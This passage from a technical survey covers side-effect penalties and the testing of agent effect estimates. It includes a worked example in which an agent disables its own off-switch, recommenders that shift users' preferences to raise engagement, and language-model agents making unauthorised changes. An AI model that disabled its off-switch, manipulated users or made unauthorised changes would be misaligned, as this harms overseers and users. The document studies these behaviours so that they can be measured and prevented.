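Krakovna and colleagues confirmed both failures with trained agents and found that a penalty with the wrong baseline could be worse than no penalty. They scaled scores from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best. In Sushi, an agent without a penalty scored 0.8, while agents that combined the starting-state baseline with either of the two main deviation measures scored 0. In Vase, an agent without a penalty scored 0.98, while several agents with the initial-inaction baseline scored 0.

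### Effects that arrive late

The stepwise baseline has a gap of its own. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the next step. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the agent never pays for it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two inaction rollouts, which are predictions of what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. One starts from the current state and the other from the baseline state. Each rollout has the value

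RV = (1 − γ)(V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

where Vₖ is the value of the state k steps ahead, and γ, a number slightly below 1, gives later states less weight. Let V be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it has broken. If the vase breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt, that rollout is worth 1 − γ², while the rollout in which the vase stays off the belt is worth 1. The difference is γ², or 0.98 for γ = 0.99. Without the rollouts it would be zero.

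Even with rollouts, the null action can be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road. Doing nothing would lead to a crash at almost any moment, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, point out that such an agent might even conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive action. Following the road would be a better baseline, but a similar one is hard to define for every task. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction, partly because inaction then never incurs a penalty, the same property that causes the problem in the driving example.

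### Relative reachability and attainable utility

The penalty also needs a deviation measure. One candidate is how hard it is to get from the current state to the baseline state, but this reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. Breaking one vase then costs as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states y:

d(s; s′) = average over y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

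R(s; y) measures how easily the agent can reach y from s. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can reach y at all and 0 otherwise.

In the earlier grid world without its spider, for example, the agent can reach all 600 arrangements of itself and the box when the box is away from the walls. Once the box is against a wall, the agent can only slide it along that wall, which leaves 120 arrangements. With the box in a corner, only 24 remain. Pushing the box against a wall therefore carries a penalty of 480/600 = 0.8, and pushing it from there into a corner adds 96/600 = 0.16. The simpler measure would give each push the maximum penalty of 1.

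Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed together with the stepwise baseline, replaces states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. These can be random. The agent does not pursue them, but it pays for changing how well it could:

penalty = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

AUP reward = task reward − λ · penalty / sum over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅)

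Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward of kind i that the agent could collect by taking action a in state s and then acting to maximize that reward. Suppose three such totals are 10, 10 and 10 after doing nothing, and 10, 4 and 13 after a push. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences, 0 + 6 + 3 = 9. With λ = 0.67, the push reduces the agent's reward by 0.67 × 9/30 ≈ 0.2, where 30 is the sum of the three totals after doing nothing.

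The absolute value penalizes gains as much as losses. Turner and colleagues wanted this because an agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to collect almost any reward, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from disabling the switch.

The off-switch example also shows why it matters what the agent is assumed to do after its first step. Suppose the agent will shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and an auxiliary reward gives 1 for each step it stays on. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 1/(1 − γ). Doing nothing for one step is worth γ/(1 − γ), because Q is calculated as if the agent will disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is the difference between these values, which is only 1. If disabling the switch were instead compared with continuing to do nothing and shutting down, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with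 the paper's γ of 0.996.

### Results in small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five small grids. The agent should not push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, return a rescued vase to a conveyor belt, or block a pallet on its way to someone. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome in each grid.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
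|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, initial inaction | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| AUP, starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, initial inaction | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, stepwise, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, stepwise, no rollouts | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, stepwise, with rollouts | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

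The failures correspond closely to the baselines the agents used. The starting-state agent blocked the pallet, and both initial-inaction agents put the vase back. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used a stepwise baseline and penalized gains as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues found that both deviation measures did well in Sushi, Vase and the crate world when they used the stepwise baseline.

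These agents did not have to learn what would happen if they did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues took the outcomes of null actions from a perfect simulator, and their agents learned only which states they could reach from which others. Turner and colleagues' planning agents used a perfect model to look nine steps ahead, along with Q-values that another agent had learned by trial and error. That other agent, the one without rollouts in the table, had no model, so it had to rely on the one-step comparison, and it failed to leave the off-switch alone. The results are good evidence about which baseline to choose, but they do not show that an agent can estimate that baseline over many steps from its own experience.

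### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to test side effects in larger and less predictable worlds. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. Other patterns, made of green cells, do not affect its reward and are easy to destroy by accident. Some levels contain spawners, which create new cells at random.

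Wainwright and Eckersley use the simulator to score side effects against the initial-inaction baseline. Because of chance and chaos, there is no single state the world would have reached without the agent. They therefore let the world run for 1,000 steps after the episode, do the same with a copy in which the agent never acted, and average each set of states. The score measures how far the green cells would have to move to turn one average into the other. In random levels, even two runs without an agent differ by about 10 per cent of the average number of randomly changing cells. Wainwright and Eckersley intend the score only for testing, so the agent has no incentive to undo its own good results.

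In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained AUP agents in SafeLife without giving them a model. Each agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and an encoder learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. They used that number as the only auxiliary reward and trained a network for a million steps to estimate its Q-values. The agent then learned its task with a penalty based on those estimates. The table compares it with an agent trained with the same learning algorithm, PPO, but no penalty.

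| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO | Reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, fewer green cells | 28% | higher |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | similar |
| Create patterns near random spawners | 39% | 111% |

They also tried a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. This led to fewer side effects than AUP in two of the three tasks without spawners, where the agent was the main source of change. With spawners, the agent usually earned no reward and wandered erratically, which reflects the same weakness that the starting-state baseline showed in much smaller worlds.

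AUP's success is harder to explain. A single auxiliary reward worked well, but four or eight did worse, which surprised the researchers. They tested the agents in the same levels used for training, and the results varied between sets of levels. The agents destroyed fewer green patterns, but the score does not measure how accurate the network's estimates for doing nothing were. Those estimates also concern a single null action, as in the off-switch example, so they can miss a delayed effect that the agent could still prevent at the next step.

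### How a recommender changes its users

The items a recommender system shows people can change what they want, but their tastes also change for other reasons. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to estimate, before a particular recommender is deployed, how much it would change people's tastes.

They describe a user's preferences at time t by a vector uₜ and an item by a vector x, so that the user's engagement with the item is x·uₜ. The data contain only the items on offer and the user's choices. To infer preferences from these, Carroll and colleagues assume that they know how people choose:

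P(user chooses x) ∝ (share of x among the items on offer) × exp(β x·uₜ)

where β measures how consistently the user picks the preferred items. A transformer network receives a user's history and predicts the next preferences. The formula converts these into predicted choices, and training compares the predictions with the choices the user made. To predict the effect of a new recommender, they let it select items for the model, sample a choice, add that choice to the history and repeat. As with any rollout, errors can accumulate.

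Their main baseline is a recommender that shows random items. They call the resulting changes natural preference shifts, and use them to approximate having no recommender. This is closer to an average over actions than to a null action, since random items influence people too. The size of the induced shift is

D = sum over t of E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜ*]

Here xₜ is the item chosen under the recommender being tested, uₜ is the user's preferences under that recommender, and uₜ* is the preferences the user would have had with random items. D is large if users enjoy what they choose only because the recommender has changed their preferences.

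Carroll and colleagues used simulated users. They collected 10,000 histories of ten steps each under a mixture of recommenders, and used 7,500 of them for training. They made users with certain preferences more predictable, so a recommender could increase long-term engagement by pushing users towards those preferences. One recommender that maximised long-term engagement achieved a total of 7.49. The same choices were worth −1.09 when judged by the preferences users would have had if they had been shown random items, so the difference, D, was 8.58.

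Because the users were simulated, the true rules of preference change are known. For four recommenders, the table compares the learned model's estimates of D with values computed from those rules, using the engagement totals that Carroll and colleagues report. The penalty discouraged departures from both the initial preferences and the natural shifts.

| Recommender | D from the true rules | D from the learned model |
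|---|---|---|
| Trained on the simulated users, no penalty | 8.58 | 3.53 |
| Trained on the simulated users, with penalty | 0.71 | 1.54 |
| Trained on the learned model, no penalty | 8.23 | 5.01 |
| Trained on the learned model, with penalty | 1.05 | 1.37 |

The learned model correctly identified which recommenders changed users most, and training recommenders with the penalty greatly reduced how much they changed users. But the model detected only 41 and 61 per cent of the shift caused by the two recommenders trained without the penalty. It would be useful for deciding which recommender to investigate, but not for measuring how much a recommender has changed people.

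Even the ranking would be less certain with real users, because nobody can observe their preferences directly and the assumed choice formula may be wrong. Carroll and colleagues found that predictions remained good under one incorrect formula, and that errors in predicting observable choices helped reveal the mistake. They also expect real preferences to change in more complicated ways, which would require more data from more varied recommenders.

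### Re-running language-model agents

Language-model agents can send emails, edit files and issue refunds, so their side effects matter too. Researchers can sometimes measure these effects without separating them from background change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of 2,211 runs by reading them from the agent's own record of tool use and replaying them on a fixed starting state, where nothing else was changing.

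Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, looks for the step of a run that caused the outcome. The method keeps the steps before a chosen one, lets the agent choose again at that step, and runs the agent forward many times. The agent's own policy therefore serves as the baseline and also determines the later steps. Because the agent samples every later step again, an early, irrelevant step can appear to matter just because repeating it gives the agent another chance at the decisive step. Shah therefore attributes the outcome to the last step at which choosing again still has a clear effect.

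That rule cannot divide responsibility between steps that cause a failure only together, like the two keys of the safe. For these cases, Shah uses the Shapley value, which averages a step's contribution over all possible orders of adding the steps. In an artificial example where two steps both had to go wrong, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 out of a true total of 0.91. Shah tested it only on artificial examples like this one, where the answer was known.

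Re-running an agent also requires restoring the chance events. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this with a fixed policy in place of a language model, in an environment where tools failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run for 9 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. This happened because the saved states left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. When they restored that too, every copy matched the original run. Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed the error, and so would comparing final results, which were the same in every case.

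## How a claimed separation is tested

The strongest test uses counterfactual pairs from a simulator. The tester restores the same state and random seed, replaces the agent's action with the null action, and compares the two outcomes. The learner can train on an ordinary log or on video without seeing these pairs, because the tester uses them only to score the learner's answers.

The scoring has to match what the model is claimed to estimate. The button that reverses a hidden coin has an average effect of zero, but a model that predicts zero would be off by 1 on every pair, even though that error is unavoidable. A fairer test repeats the comparison with many random seeds and averages the differences.

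Restoring the seed may not be enough either. Suppose a simulator draws one random number to decide whether a pushed box slips, and the next to decide where the spider moves. If the agent stays put, the simulator skips the first draw, so the spider gets a different number and may move elsewhere. The subtraction then counts the spider's step as an effect of the push. Giving the spider its own random number generator prevents this. Testers should also repeat the original action from the restored state, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp did, to check that the outcome stays the same.

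Such a test is rarely possible on physical systems, because nobody can restore the exact temperature of a robot's motors or replay a gust of wind. In those cases, repeated trials with randomly chosen actions can check only the actions' average effects.

Testers can also add a background change of known size. In *Knocked Off Course*, Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar (2026) did this with simulated robots that follow a person. They moved or turned the robot after its commanded step, then compared each disturbed episode with an undisturbed run of the same episode. Repeating undisturbed runs changed the success rate by less than one percentage point, so chance differences between runs explain little of the drop in performance they measured.

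### One wrong pixel

Testing a pixel mask requires knowing which pixels the agent controlled. Corcoll and colleagues determined this in Montezuma's Revenge by restoring saved states. In their three grid worlds, they instead listed the objects that the agent can control and marked the areas of those that had changed. They then kept only the pixels that visibly changed, so these masks cannot include a change that the agent prevented.

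They scored the masks with

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of controlled pixels the model found, FP the number it marked wrongly and FN the number it missed. If a frame has 50 controlled pixels and the model finds them all but also marks one wrong pixel, the score is 100/101, or 0.99. If the frame has no controlled pixels and the model marks none, the formula gives 0/0, which counts as a perfect 1. One wrong pixel then gives 0/1, or 0, even though the model is right about the other 4,095 pixels of a 64-by-64 picture.

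The Controlled Effect Network's score in Montezuma's Revenge fell during training because of how frames with no controlled pixels are scored. Such a frame scores 1 if the network marks nothing and 0 if it marks even one pixel. Early in training the network marked almost nothing, so it got these frames right. As it became better at finding controlled pixels, it also began to mark stray ones. Suppose 60 of 100 test frames have no controlled pixels. A network that marks nothing scores 1 on those frames and 0 on the other 40, for an average of 0.60. If it learns to score 0.9 on the 40 but marks one stray pixel in each of the 60, its average drops to 0.36. Testers can avoid this by scoring the two kinds of frame separately and counting stray pixels in frames where the agent controls nothing.

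F1 also penalizes a wrong pixel equally whether it is beside the agent or on the far side of the screen. The mask records only whether the predicted effect exceeds a threshold, not its size or direction, so a model that predicted a light would turn off when it actually turned on could still get a perfect score.

### What a probe should fail to predict

If a representation copied the whole picture, a probe could use it to predict everything the agent controls. A good representation must therefore also keep the probe from predicting background change.

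A failed separation can be hard to recognise. In Montezuma's Revenge, Corcoll and colleagues used a probe to classify whether the skull's position had increased, decreased or stayed the same. The probe scored 0.61, but its score fell to about 0.35 when they excluded the agent's deaths, the only times the skull stops.

Suppose, for a rough calculation, that the score is a plain average of F1 over the three answers and that the skull moves left and right equally often. A probe that recognises every death and otherwise always answers "left" scores 1 for "still", 0.67 for "left" and 0 for "right", an average of 0.56. Without the deaths, always answering "left" averages 0.33. The reported scores are close to these, so the representation may have contained almost nothing about the skull's direction. A useful check would be to train a second probe on the agent's true state alone, because only what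 the representation predicts beyond that probe would be evidence of leaked background.

A probe can also fail because it is too simple. A linear probe cannot recover a bit that the representation stores only as an XOR with another bit, though a later network might. Lee and colleagues used two other measures in a small grid world whose bottom row flickered at random. One was the error in rebuilding that row from the latent action, which should be high. The other was how much the latent action changed when only the background differed, which should be low. Ordinary training did worse on both as the flicker became stronger. But a constant latent action would score perfectly on the second measure and well on the first, so neither is enough without a test of whether the latent action encodes the agent's action.

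Information that a probe can read may still not influence what the agent does. Zlotnikov and colleagues tested this in three models that convert camera images and a description of a person into movement commands. They turned the robot abruptly, as a bump would, and trained a linear probe to read the direction of the turn from the model's internal state. They included a turn only if the model's preceding decision contained no turn command, so that the probe could not infer the direction from the robot's own command.

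A probe could read the direction of large turns inside all three models. The researchers then rendered each turn again in the opposite direction, with every earlier frame unchanged, and replaced the component that the probe reads in the original run with the same component from the mirrored run. If the model used that component, its next command should have changed about as much as it did in the mirrored run, but it changed only a few per cent as much. A scripted controller that was given the direction found the person again more often than one that guessed, so the information would have been useful.

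### Recovering the action

For latent actions, the usual test is whether a linear probe can recover the true action from the code. A low error shows that the code contains the action, but not that it leaves out the background.

Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*, tested both the code and the representation on four simulated bodies with video backgrounds. They froze the background or the agent, measured how much the code changed in each case, and calculated the background's share of the total change. They also searched frames with other backgrounds for the one whose representation was most similar to a given frame's, and counted the match as correct if its pose was among the 1 per cent closest to that frame's pose. Finally, they recoloured the agent and measured how much the representation changed, relative to the distance between the representations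 of two random frames.

LAPO predicts pixels, while LAOM predicts learned features. Agent-State LAM, the researchers' own method, compresses each frame into a short code and trains that code to distinguish the frame from its neighbours. The action errors below are for the hopper only, and the other figures are averages over all four bodies.

| Method | Action error | Background's share of response | Correct pose matches | Change after recolouring |
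|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 16.55 | 76% | 18% | 2% |
| LAOM | 2.70 | 40% | 40% | 15% |
| LAOM with optical flow | 2.35 | 44% | 46% | 12% |
| LAOM with 128,000 action labels | 0.78 | 25% | 56% | 13% |
| Agent-State LAM | 1.14 | 9% | 63% | 1% |

Action labels gave the lowest action error, but the background still produced a quarter of the code's response, compared with 9 per cent for Agent-State LAM. Adding optical flow to LAOM reduced the action error but slightly increased the background's share. A ranking by action error alone would not show either result. The recolouring test can also mislead. LAPO did well on it despite depending most on the background, probably because LAPO works with pixels and the agent covers few of them.

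The behaviour policy can also make an action easy to recover. In the grid world of Lee and colleagues, the controllable square followed a fixed, winding path, so its position determined its next action. A code that recorded only the position could pass an action probe without representing any change. Testing the same code on data from randomly chosen actions would expose this.

A low error may also apply to only part of the action. On real robot video, Lee and colleagues measured how well the code predicted the hand's change of position. They left out the hand's rotation and the gripper because no model predicted those better than guessing the average. An action probe also can't show whether the code includes effects on other objects, such as the box in the grid world.

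### Agreement with the true state

In a simulated world, testers can compare a learned representation with the true endogenous state. But Levine and colleagues show that the smallest endogenous state isn't always unique, as with the lamp and the warning light. An encoder that records whether the two match is valid, but it would look no better than guessing if a tester compared it with the lamp alone.

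Levine and colleagues checked whether each encoder was valid and whether it was as small as possible. In one world, with 1,600 steps of data and predictions up to two steps apart, AC-State found a valid encoder in every run, but the encoder was as small as possible in only 30 per cent of runs. The larger encoders were good enough for planning, but they also recorded some of the background, which a test of validity alone would have missed.

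The planning test in the mazes allowed the agent no new observations, because it could have used them to correct mistakes caused by a faulty representation. Even without them, an agent with a faulty representation often reached its goal. In one setting of AC-State on the nine mazes, no encoder reached the required 98 per cent of goals at any of the six checks during training, yet the plans succeeded in 60 per cent of trials on average. A moderate average success rate is therefore weak evidence that a representation is correct.

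As with RunBot's speed, even perfect agreement with the endogenous state would not show how much of a change the agent caused.

### Reward on a later task

A representation may help an agent earn more reward for reasons other than a correct separation. In *Ego-Foresight*, Nunes, Dehban and colleagues (2024) added a prediction task to a standard reinforcement learning agent. A small part of the agent's representation had to predict how the robot would look after a planned series of actions, while the rest kept a description of the scene. The robot first made 25,000 random movements because purposeful ones were too uniform for this task.

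Adding the prediction task improved on the original agent in 17 of 25 tasks, though not in the tests with distracting backgrounds. In one task, the model predicted the movement of a hammer along with the arm that held it. In another, the robot opened a door, but the model predicted only the arm's movement. The prediction task improved learning there too, although the agent's goal was to move the door. Nunes and colleagues suggest that the prediction task also works as regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting accidental details. The higher reward could therefore come partly from regularisation.

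A low reward alone doesn't show whether the problem lies in the code or in the policy that chooses it. Fechner and colleagues gave MaskLAM exact masks from the simulator and found that its error in recovering the actions of simulated bodies was 0.205 without distractors and 0.206 with them. Yet the resulting policies' performance fell from 51 to 38 per cent of the expert's. The code may have lost something that the probe did not measure, or the policy, which receives the same distracting images, may have chosen the right code less reliably.

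### Current benchmarks

The simulated bodies with changing backgrounds, colours and camera positions come from the Distracting Control Suite. Fechner and colleagues used its easier setting, with four background videos. For the robot arms, they made their own version of the Meta-World tasks, with 90 background videos.

Distractors can reverse how methods rank. On the robot arms without distractors, LAPO had the lowest action error and the highest success rate (85 per cent) of the methods compared. With video backgrounds, its success rate fell to 64 per cent, and only one method did worse.

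A moving background is easy to tell from the agent if the two look different. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) makes the separation harder by adding moving objects that resemble the target. It includes a navigation task, a pushing task and a robot-arm task, each with nine levels of difficulty. The target moves in the same way at every level, and each image with distractors has a counterpart without them, so a tester can check directly whether a representation changes when only the distractors do.

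These benchmarks leave out much of what happens in real video. Fechner and colleagues acknowledge that their distractors are synthetic. They also found no clear difference between hiding the background from the model and ignoring its errors there. They explain that the agents in these tests move mostly under their own power, so the background contains little information about the action. In a video of someone on an escalator, hiding the steps would make it hard for a model to distinguish walking from being carried.

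### Changing the test conditions

In the benchmarks above, the added distractors move independently of the agent. Correlated distractors are a harder test, and can arise because the agent reacts to the background, as a driver reacts to a traffic light. A tester could train a model on recordings in which a robot usually moves left when a light is on, then test it on recordings in which the robot usually moves right when the light is on. A model that had used the light to infer the action would do much worse on the second set. If the background reacts to the agent instead, as when a pedestrian steps aside for a robot, that reaction is a controlled effect and the model should not discard it.

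Changing the behaviour policy is a useful test even without distractors. For example, a tester could train CEN under two policies and check its estimates against restored states. If the tester used the same baseline both times, this would show how much the estimates depend on the agent's policy.

Testing a model on backgrounds absent from its training data shows whether it has learned to ignore backgrounds in general or only the ones it has seen. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) reports that distractors rare in the training data often warp or disappear when a world model predicts several frames ahead. This could corrupt an estimate of the agent's effect made by subtracting the prediction for doing nothing from the prediction for an action. If a passer-by vanished only from the prediction for the action, the estimate would wrongly include the disappearance as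 an effect of that action.

The type of disturbance also matters. Zlotnikov and colleagues found that a constant push in one direction reduced the successes of two models, Uni-NaVid by 66 per cent and OmTrackVLA by 59 per cent. When the robot instead veered to one side as it moved, the reductions were 54 and 80 per cent. A benchmark with only one of these disturbances would have given the wrong idea of which model was more robust in general.

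An action's effects can be distant or delayed. The Lights world tests only distance, because its lights respond immediately. To test for delayed effects, restore the same state in two copies of the world, let the agent act in one and do nothing in the other, and then run both for many steps with the same later actions. If the test compared only the next frame, it would not detect a lamp that comes on five steps after the agent presses its switch, and a model that also missed the lamp would get a perfect score.

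| Claim | A test that could refute it |
|---|---|
| The model estimates how much of a change the action caused | Restore the state and chance events, take the baseline action, and compare the difference with the estimate |
| The mask marks only what the agent controlled | Count marked pixels in frames where the agent controlled nothing |
| The representation leaves out the background | Change only the background and see whether the representation changes |
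| The latent action contains the true action | Predict the action from the code in recordings of random behaviour |
| The learned state contains everything the agent controls | Plan routes to random goals and follow them without new observations |
| The agent uses the separated information | Replace only that information and see whether the agent acts differently |
| The method captures delayed effects | Run both restored copies for many steps before comparing them |
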